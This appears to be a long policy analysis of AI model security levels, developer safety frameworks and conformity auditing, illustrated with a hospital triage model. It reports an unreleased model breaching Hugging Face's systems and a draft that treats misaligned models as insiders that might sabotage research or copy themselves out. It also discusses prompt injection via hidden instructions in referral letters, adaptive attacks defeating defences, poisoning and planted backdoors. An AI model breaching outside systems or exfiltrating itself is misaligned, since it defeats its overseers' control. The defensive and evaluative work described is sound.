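RAND presents its levels as advice rather than a standard. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to turn the highest level, SL5, into requirements. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the group had about 40 people and wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, it had a technical section of about 100 people and a first draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The group aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

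The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that NIST is also adapting to AI. It concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, because a company cannot quickly rebuild a data centre or redesign a chip. The main parts fit together as follows:

1. The developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world.
2. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there.
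3. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. For larger transfers, staff have to carry encrypted storage devices.
4. Encrypted links between buildings pass through two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.
5. Staff may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted only after the strictest vetting, and never alone.

The hospital could not send a triage request to such a network. Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design would suit a model used only on site. If the company also sold online access to the same model, a thief would target the copy that serves customers.

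The draft is broader than the RAND report. It covers research results, training data and model outputs as well as weights, and it also addresses tampering and disruption. It treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a possible insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. Many of the same barriers would help against this threat, but the draft has no measures specific to it yet.

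Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in outside data, or whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. If the links cannot, training one model across several sites might become impractical. Current AI chips are also not secure enough, partly because commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

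RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to the methods and design knowledge that make models better, and identifies 44 routes by which attackers could obtain them. Even a perfect enclave would not contain all of this knowledge, because some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which no limit on outgoing data would catch.

### What the developers promise

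Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company plans to keep its protections at least as strong as the existing ones and to fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. SL4 appears only among the recommendations, for models that could replace rare experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, the first in the current series, on 24 February.

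The company's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If careful companies slow down, it argues, those with the weakest protection will set the pace. A simple calculation supports part of this argument for theft. Suppose three developers have similar models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 27%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 2%, the total still falls to about 21%, but if all three do so, it falls to about 6%.

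Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April, links each dangerous capability to a level:

- Models that greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation get level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers that are not states.
- Models that substantially speed up AI research get level 3.
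- Models that can fully automate a research team's work get level 4, provided that the whole field does the same.

Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so Google's level 3 may involve different measures from RAND's SL3. Google can also accept a lower level for a model if its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities, so two companies with weak security could each cite the other to justify it.

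Google justifies level 2+ on weapons by arguing that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to have the skills to steal it. However, a capable group could steal the weights and publish them for anyone to use. Google mentions leaks as a danger, but it bases its case for the lower level on who would gain most from the model.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, asks the company to discuss which attackers it does and does not plan to withstand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security risk management in a separate section.

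Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the main duty as "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life. The appropriate measures depend on the "Security Goal", in which each provider names the attackers it intends to stop (ALLAI, 2025). These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers.

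The code's third draft, from March 2025, would have set the same minimum goal for every signatory: RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final text is easier to adapt, but a provider that does not expect a state attack can set a goal that excludes state attackers. The code is stricter about measures than Principle 3 of prEN 18282, because a provider that replaces a listed measure has to achieve the same objective by other means.

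Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

| Document | Attackers it aims to stop | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues | The strongest states | Whether the controls exist, using methods that assessors already know; the draft binds nobody |
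| Anthropic | Mainly individuals and small teams; state-level security is a recommendation for the industry | Public risk reports with sensitive details removed; outside review for highly capable models |
| Google | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; leading states only for models that automate AI research | Little, because Google judges its own tests and decides whether its security is adequate |
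| OpenAI, April 2025 version | No named class | Little, because an internal group advises, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees them |
| EU code, Samwald and colleagues | Those the provider names, including insiders and non-state outsiders | The Commission can request information; the public sees much less |

A commentary on the third row, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the move to level 2+ an improvement but finds the governance section thin. None of the three companies unconditionally promises in these policies to stop a leading state from stealing model weights.

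### Would anyone know if a level failed?

Security levels give people specific targets to compare. A government can ask for SL3 by a certain date, and a customer can ask two vendors which level they meet, though it is difficult to verify their answers. "Appropriate" security, as in prEN 18282, is not specific enough for either purpose.

At the lower levels, a developer can test its security by hiring people to try to steal the weights. A test on the scale of an SL3 attack needs about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million, which is affordable for a company that spends far more on training. An equivalent test for SL5 would need 1,000 people with secret techniques and $1 billion. Only a few governments could attempt that, and they might not want to reveal the techniques. Several developers have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors, who could still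 check whether the isolated network and the guards exist, but not whether they would stop an attack.

The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence that a developer is secure. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the strongest state attacks. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer could stop all such attacks. Suppose also that if it could not, there is a 60% chance that a state steals the weights within a year, and a 20% chance that anyone notices the theft. A year without a known theft is then certain for a secure developer and 88% likely for an insecure one (1 − 0.6 × 0.2), so such a year raises the outsider's estimate from 50% to only 53%.

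Even good security can fail if attackers try often enough. An SL4 system can "likely" stop *most* standard operations by leading states, and RAND estimates that the top countries can carry out more than 100 of these a year. If ten such operations targeted one developer and each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A statement such as "we meet SL4" is therefore best read as a claim about security measures. Developers could make it more informative by publishing what they tested, how large the attacking team was and how far it got, while leaving out details that would help a thief. In its critique, AI Lab Watch asked OpenAI for something similar.

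### Does strong security cost too much?

Higher security can slow research because fewer people can work with the weights, new code needs approval, and outside tools may not run at all. Google cites "costs to innovation" as a reason not to go beyond level 2+ for models that help with cyberattacks, even though it accepts that well-resourced states might want these models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI recently paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause was largely about containing the company's own models, but tighter infrastructure controls can slow research whatever their purpose.

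Nearly every other safeguard on an advanced model protects the public only while its weights are secure. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but someone who steals the weights can train away the refusals and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it.

Both arguments can be partly right, depending on how much security slows research and how much it lowers the risk of theft. As a rough example, suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and a theft would let them catch up completely. Security that slows its research by 5% loses about 0.6 months of progress a year. It saves more time than it loses, on average, if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than ten percentage points, because 10% of six months is also 0.6 months. This estimate counts only the developer's lead. Including harm to the public would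 justify a greater slowdown, though a measure that barely lowers the risk would still not be worthwhile.

Nobody has good figures for either side of that tradeoff. Developers could at least measure the slowdown, for example by comparing how long the same work takes inside and outside a restricted environment. They also need not cut off everyone who studies a model, because, as RAND points out, better interfaces let researchers run experiments on it without being able to copy it.

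### When open models are months behind

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by months. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies of weights that are already public is pointless. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than an open-weight model, and Google may lower its recommended level if public models with weaker security are about as capable. If the hospital's vendor started from an open-weight model, guarding the original weights would achieve nothing, but the fine-tuned copy could still expose patients' information.

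Securing the weights of a closed model helps preserve its lead until open models catch up. If an equivalent open model will appear in six months and a thief takes the weights after two, the thief gains four months. A billion-dollar defence may be justified even if each theft gains so little time, because a thief who can get in once may be able to do it again. A rival that stole each new model could stay level with the leader indefinitely instead of always being months behind. The lead may also be longer than public comparisons suggest, since developers keep some of their strongest models unreleased for a time.

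How much a few months matter depends on whether anyone can use them. If a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, the software makers can use it to find and fix those flaws before attackers have anything as capable. Google cites this kind of adaptation as a reason for lower security on cyber capabilities, but an early theft would take away the time that adaptation needs. For biological weapons, a few months may help less because defences take longer to build. For a model that can automate AI research, six months could be decisive if the thief used the model to build its successor.

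The case for SL4 or SL5 is therefore strongest during the short period between a model gaining a dangerous capability and an open model matching it. Developers could then lower the security level, which would reduce the burden on research. They would first need to check that an open model has that particular capability, because it could match a closed model on general tests and still be much worse at designing a pathogen.

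## How compliance is tested and audited

To check whether a hospital conforms with EN 304 223 or a developer meets SL4, an auditor has to work through five elements. The requirement is the sentence in the standard. The claim is the organisation's account of how it meets that requirement. The evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a file, a log or a contract. The test is what the auditor does with the evidence, and the pass rule states which results are good enough. Without a pass rule, two auditors can get the same result from the same test and reach opposite verdicts.

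ETSI already has a procedure for testing the compliance of connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. One document sets the baseline requirements, and another, TS 103 701, explains how to assess devices against them. The manufacturer states which provisions the device meets and how. Testers check whether the described design would satisfy each provision and then whether the device matches the description. Germany's cybersecurity office, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, says the method makes test results comparable.

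The counterpart for AI is TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*. ETSI refers readers of EN 304 223 to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems. According to Wired-Gov, a British government news service, TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, a month after ETSI adopted EN 304 223, so early users of EN 304 223 had to devise their own tests.

Compliance is harder to test under TS 104 216 than under its predecessor. The device standard deals with elementary weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and a tester can quickly find out whether every camera ships with the same password. Some provisions of EN 304 223 are about as easy to check, but others are much harder. The table works through one of each, using invented claims from the triage example.

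| Step | Published hashes (5.2.4-1.2) | Withstanding attacks (5.1.2-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Developers release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others | Developers and System Operators design and implement AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks |
| Claim | The vendor publishes a hash for every file it delivers | Hidden instructions in a letter do not lower a patient's urgency rating |
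| Evidence | The delivered files and the published list | The threat analysis, the design, earlier test results and the exact version tested |
| Test | Compute each file's hash and compare it with the list | Run automated trials, then give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time |
| Pass rule | Every file is on the list and every hash matches | Not in the standard |

An auditor could finish the first column in an afternoon, but would still have to decide whether "model components" means only the weights or also the configuration files. The provision also does not name a hash function, so a vendor might use MD5, an old one for which researchers can produce two different files with the same hash. A vendor that only offers its model online delivers no files, so the right verdict is "not applicable". The same verdict applies to the hospital's fine-tuned weights as long as the hospital does not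 share them.

### What a hash, a signature and a list of parts can prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code called a hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so a computer that tried a billion billion files a second would need, on average, more than 10⁵¹ years to find a second file with a given hash. If the hashes match, the hospital can be confident that its file is identical to the one the vendor hashed.

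ETSI wants hashes to let others verify the "authenticity" of components, but a hash alone cannot do this, because an attacker may replace both the model and its published hash. A digital signature made with the vendor's secret key exposes such a swap. Large models consist of many files, so the vendor can list their hashes in one document and sign that.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly these files, but not that this person was authorized to use the key or knew what was in the model. Old signatures usually remain valid, so an attacker who cannot forge one could still send the hospital last year's signed model, with a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. The hospital therefore needs to check the version as well as the signature.

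A bill of materials lists what went into a system. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI models and datasets. The list is most useful when someone discovers a problem with a component. For example, if researchers report that a public dataset contains poisoned articles, a hospital with a searchable list can find out within minutes whether its vendor declared that dataset.

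The list of training datasets is the vendor's own declaration, and the hospital cannot tell from the weights whether the vendor left one out. Retraining the model to check would cost about as much as the original training and might not reproduce the same weights, because small rounding differences build up when thousands of chips work in parallel. An auditor with access to the vendor's storage and purchase records could compare them with the list, which would be less conclusive than retraining but affordable.

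A poisoned model can come with a correct hash, a valid signature and a complete bill of materials. If an attacker altered the training articles before the vendor collected them, the vendor will hash, sign and list the resulting model without knowing it is poisoned. These tools establish which model the hospital has and where it came from, but someone has to test the model to learn how it behaves.

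### Turning "withstand" into something testable

The hospital has to replace "withstand" with a narrower claim before an auditor can judge whether it meets provision 5.1.2-2. It could claim that a person who can send referral letters, but cannot see the weights or the system prompt, will lower a patient's rating in no more than 1% of attempts. An auditor can test that because it specifies the attacker, the access, the harm and the limit. But the auditor is then testing the hospital's claim rather than ETSI's requirement. Another hospital could choose a weaker attacker and a limit of 5%, and both would report that they had passed.

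CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 resembles a test plan. Its clause on testing separates tests for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and the exploitation of models or algorithms. The part on adversarial attacks covers, in order, identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

Assumptions about an attacker's access and time can determine the test result. If the hospital's vendor started from an open-weight model, an attacker can download a model very similar to the triage model and practise on it in private for months. Testers with only the referral portal and a week would be much weaker than that attacker. Giving them the weights and the system prompt partly makes up for their lack of time.

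Another subclause covers "composite and red-team testing". At the hospital, a composite test could follow the forged letter from the stolen portal password to the nurse on a crowded night, and catch the shared failures that separate tests miss.

The last subclause covers acceptance criteria. It shares a page with five other headings in the English edition of the draft, so it can hardly contain a numerical limit for each kind of attack. A single limit for all systems would be a bad idea anyway, since a triage system and a program that screens job applicants have different stakes. But the final text should require the provider to set its limit before testing and to record who chose it and why. Otherwise a provider could test first and then choose a limit just above the result.

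### When nobody has the answer sheet

A test oracle is a rule that turns a test result into a verdict. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers oracles separately from methods for generating tests and criteria for when to stop testing. According to a summary by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, a passed test means that the test detected no vulnerability. The system may still have one, though a reader of a certificate may easily assume it has none.

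Testers can check a payroll program's output with arithmetic, but nobody has a list of the correct ratings for every letter a triage model might read, and two experienced doctors may rate the same patient differently. Testers can partly avoid this problem by having the model rate a genuine letter, then adding a hidden instruction and having it rate the letter again. If the rating changes, the attack has worked, regardless of which rating was correct. Because language models often give different answers to the same input, testers need to repeat both steps several times to distinguish the attack's effect from chance.

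This method works for hidden instructions because they should have no effect on the rating, but it does not work for false statements in the forged letter. A sentence claiming that the patient has had the same harmless chest pain for ten years should affect the rating if it is true, and the model cannot detect that it is false. Testing cannot fix this, so the hospital has to confirm who wrote the letter or keep such statements from lowering a rating.

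An audit result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. ETSI (2026) argued that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 describes a method for automated, ongoing conformity assessment. The hospital could automate much of this with a nightly program that recomputes the hash of the weights, lists the triage account's permissions and tests the system on a fixed set of doctored letters. If the vendor hosts the model, the hospital has no file to hash and would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

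Automated checks mostly repeat known attacks. Real attackers study a defence and adapt to it, and tests that leave this out can be badly misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models ignore their safety training. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 in more than 90% of attempts. The original evaluations may have been accurate for the attacks they used, but they did little to measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

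Many evaluations also leave out the uncertainty in their results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most of these were not security tests, but an auditor who receives only a score from a vendor also can't tell how uncertain the result is. A system with no failures in 20 trials looks better than one with eight in 1,000 only because its sample is so small.

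### Three hundred clean trials

Imagine that testers draw 300 doctored letters at random from a large collection and the triage system resists all of them. If its true failure rate on such letters were 1%, a clean run would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper limit *p* after *n* clean trials solves

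(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large *n* is close to 3/n. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

An attacker can send more letters with almost no effort, so even a 1% failure rate is risky. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the hospital would need a failure rate of about 0.05%, and the testers would need roughly 5,800 trials without a failure to demonstrate it. Against an attacker with 1,000 tries, they would need about 58,000.

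These figures assume the trials are independent. Test collections often contain many versions of the same idea. If the 300 letters are ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, and all ten versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 9.5%.

A company could also pass by repeating the test and showing the auditor only the best run. If its system has a true failure rate of 1%, running the 300-letter test ten times with fresh letters gives it about a 40% chance of at least one run with no failures. The pass rule should fix the number of runs in advance, and the auditor should see all of them.

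A system that passes every random test may still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker, because attackers do not choose their wording at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 always defeats the system's safeguards. A random sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first.

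Random trials are still useful for measuring how a system handles known attacks and for noticing when an update has made it worse. An auditor learns more about how the system withstands skilled attackers from a record of how many capable people tried, what access they had, how long they worked and how far they got. Such a record does not give a failure rate, and an auditor should be suspicious of anyone who derives one from it.

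The hospital can also make its system easier to audit by relying less on the model. If ordinary software prevents the model from lowering a nurse's rating, testers no longer need thousands of letters to check this. They can read the code and, because there are few possible ratings, feed it every one the model might produce to confirm that the nurse's rating never goes down. When two controls look about equally protective, the hospital should prefer the one an outsider can check.

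### Self-assessment, customer audits and certificates

The Spanish supervisor AESIA bases its non-binding guide to conformity assessment partly on ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for the subject, which distinguishes assessments by who carries them out.

| Type | Advantage | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (first party) | Cheap, and the staff know the system | The staff want to pass and share blind spots with the people who built it | The hospital checks its own fine-tuned model |
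| Customer audit (second party) | The customer will suffer from a bad result and has a reason to look hard | It takes skill and bargaining power, and every customer repeats the work | The hospital inspects the vendor's training records |
| Independent certification (third party) | One result can serve many customers | The company usually chooses and pays the certifier | An outside body certifies the vendor |

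A single hospital may have too little bargaining power to audit a large AI vendor. Several hospitals could appoint a joint auditor, which would also save the vendor from answering the same questions for each hospital.

What is assessed matters as much as who assesses it. A CEN-CENELEC technical report, listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue as *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, covers the assessment of products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise "certified AI security" when only one of its engineers holds a certificate.

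An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system. An auditor checks whether the organisation has policies for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between. It is reasonable evidence that a vendor will notice problems and deal with them. It does not cover the vendor's models, so a certified vendor's triage product could still follow every hidden instruction it received.

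A hospital that receives a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should first read the scope statement, which lists the activities and sites the auditor examined. The vendor may have certified its cloud service but left out the team that trains the models. The hospital should then check whether a national accreditation body, which oversees certifiers, has approved this certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits.

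### The hospital may assess itself

Under the AI Act, providers normally assess their own Annex III systems, which include emergency triage. The main exception is biometrics, where some providers need an outside body to do the assessment. The hospital follows the procedure the Act calls "internal control". It verifies that its quality management follows the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to examine the system before it is used on patients, though an authority can investigate later.

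An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not replace any of this work. Some of it overlaps with what the certificate requires, such as keeping records and assigning responsibilities, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

If the triage software also counts as a medical device, the device rules may determine the assessment procedure. For software whose mistakes could kill a patient, they normally require assessment by a notified body, a certifier designated by a government. EU law relaxes those rules, under certain conditions, for devices that hospitals make for their own use. A model could therefore need an outside assessment if a company sells it but not if a hospital builds it, even though the danger to patients is much the same and the company probably has more experienced engineers. Jacobs and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*,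 criticise the Act's reliance on older product laws more generally, on the grounds that the resulting risk classes do not adequately reflect risks specific to AI.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. The hospital may avoid a new assessment after each yearly fine-tuning if its first assessment describes the fine-tuning and the tests each new version has to pass. This is a good incentive because it makes the hospital set its pass rules before it knows the results.

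Self-assessment is probably the only workable rule for most high-risk systems for now, because there are too few qualified assessors to examine them all. For triage, however, the risk makes the lack of any outside check hard to justify. A modest improvement would be to require an independent security test for systems whose failure could kill someone, and leave the rest of the procedure to the provider.

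### The White House accord

The developers of the most advanced models have promised outside checks without a law that requires them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
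2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the following deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

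| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its internal team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

The last commitment is worded more softly than the others. The companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting in time, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. Stan adds that the auditors have no set date to finish their work.

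Under these deadlines, the companies may hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards those auditors would presumably apply. The standards are internal, so each company could set its own criteria for passing. Readers could not then compare two companies that had both passed, because each audit would confirm only that a company follows its own rules. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which would help if they published the results.

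The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two jobs, and the accord would be stronger if it required both. An auditor checks whether a company did what it said, for example by reading test records, while an evaluator runs the test. A company that hired only an auditor might get a clean report on a badly designed test, and one that hired only an evaluator might never learn that its staff ignored the findings.

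The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. An EU programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in Europe, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

### Who is qualified, and who is independent?

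Other areas of security testing set minimum qualifications. BSI's *Requirements for the competence of IT security conformance assessment body personnel* (2026) lists the knowledge and skills needed by people who test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and guard keys. Those testers have an advantage over people who test AI, because an encryption function has exactly one correct output for each input and key. Methods for testing advanced AI are unsettled, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists skills among the challenges for the market in outside assessments, along with quality and access to information.

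An auditor of the triage system would need to understand network security, machine learning and emergency medicine. Hardly anyone knows all three, so the hospital should look for a team and ask who will do the work. To test the team, hospital staff could plant ten known weaknesses, including a backdoor, in a copy of the system and count how many it finds. If the team finds only three, the hospital has little reason to trust it when it reports no problems. Finding nine would be a better sign, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than those of a real attacker.

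The evaluators best qualified to assess an AI company often know people who work there. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and suggested METR, a research group that tests advanced models, as an example. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the task. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

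METR deserves credit for disclosing the friendships, which do not prove that its findings are lenient. The developer's power over its evaluator is a stronger objection because it applies to any evaluator, however distant from the company. Anthropic can withdraw the access it grants, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A developer that can dismiss its evaluator has some influence over every report, even if it never uses that power.

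Some critics fear that evaluators will be too lenient with AI companies, while those who distrust effective altruism may fear that they will be too harsh. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to this movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments of this kind, which is a reason for caution but does not invalidate the question.

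OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four independent assessors including METR and Apollo Research, and linked them to the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible but says the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. An evaluator with that access can look beyond the material the company selects and find test runs that nobody mentioned.

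The field is too small to produce assessors without any ties, so the rules should make those ties visible and limit their influence. A company could appoint its auditor for a fixed term, without the right to dismiss it early over an unwelcome finding. The auditor could publish who pays it, what access it had, what it asked for and did not get, and its main conclusions, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The board committee, rather than the team under review, could choose the auditor. Companies should also disclose any auditor they approached and dropped, because trying several until one approves has the same effect as repeating a test until it passes.

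## Whether practitioners can use the standards, and whether using them helps

Before there is any work to audit, a security team has to turn the standard into tasks. A hospital's team may have only a few hours a week for this, so it needs a quick way to find the provisions that apply to its system, examples from similar organisations, and templates for the evidence an auditor will ask for. A team that looks after many systems also needs the requirements in a format that software can read, so that nobody has to copy them by hand.

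### ETSI's guide

According to the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the department commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's top-ten list for language models, to write the code's implementation guide. The guide is now ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or TR 104 128.

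For each provision, ETSI describes the threat, gives example measures and lists further reading. The examples follow four scenarios:

- an organisation builds a chatbot on a model that another company hosts;
- a software company trains an existing model further to detect fraud;
- a technology company develops a large model and sells access to it;
- a small organisation develops or adapts an open language model for a specialised use, such as contract negotiation.

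One of the chatbots belongs to a hospital, but it only gives general health advice and books appointments. The triage system also involves fine-tuning, which the fraud scenario covers, so the hospital would have to combine guidance from the chatbot and fraud scenarios.

ETSI adjusts some of its advice to the size of the organisation. A large organisation should review its training material at least once a year, while a small one can note important developments, such as a new OWASP list, and discuss them in a meeting. A small team can also describe its risk assessments on a wiki page. Other entries give little detail. The entry on training staff by role has one full example, and its other three scenarios refer back to that example.

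The guide covers prompt injection and AI agents, which are missing from the provisions of EN 304 223. ETSI suggests rating indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. This example needs care because a hospital might count the letters in its own records as internal, even though outsiders wrote many of them.

### One provision at a small shop

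Suppose an online shop with eight employees pays for access to a language model and builds a chatbot that recommends products and tracks orders. Under provision 5.1.2-6, the chatbot may have only the permissions it needs, and the shop has to assess their risks. The owner may have no idea what such an assessment involves. The guide makes it more concrete:

| ETSI's advice for chatbots | What the shop could do |
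|---|---|
| Limit the data and access for each connection | Let the chatbot see one order at a time, after the customer has logged in |
| Examine what happens if connections are used in the wrong order or for another purpose | Check whether a customer could get a refund and then cancel the return |
| List all the connections and permissions, and ask a security specialist what harm they could do | Pay a consultant for half a day to go through the list |
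| Compare the design with OWASP's entry on "excessive agency" | Leave changes of delivery address to the staff |

The second and third rows help to fill a gap in EN 304 223, which does not tell assessors to examine permissions together. However, the advice is optional and ETSI's guide leaves out how to verify conformity, so the owner has to guess what evidence to keep. A dated list of permissions with the consultant's comments would be a sensible start.

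The guide is less useful if the shop buys a finished chatbot, because the guide's chatbot examples all involve organisations that build their own. The shop would then depend mostly on provision 5.1.2-7, which requires it to investigate its supplier. ETSI advises asking the supplier for evidence that it follows the specification. If a large vendor doesn't answer a customer with eight employees, as may happen, the shop could do what ETSI suggests for small developers and read the supplier's public documentation, then write down what it covers.

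ETSI refers readers who need a risk assessment template to outside tools, such as a toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator. Any self-assessment tool is more useful if it requires evidence as well as an answer. An organization can easily say that it limits a chatbot's permissions, but it is harder to attach the list of permissions and give the date of the last review without doing the work.

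### Requirements that software can read

NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) so that organisations could exchange security information as structured data instead of documents. It uses the common file formats XML, JSON and YAML, and its main files build on one another:

1. A catalogue contains the controls, each with its own identifier and with its blanks marked separately.
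2. A profile selects controls from the catalogue, fills in blanks and adds guidance. This is the work of an overlay, so "profile" has yet another meaning here.
3. A system security plan records how an organisation meets each control.
4. Assessment files record the tests and their results under the same identifiers.
5. A plan of action lists the remaining problems and the dates for fixing them.

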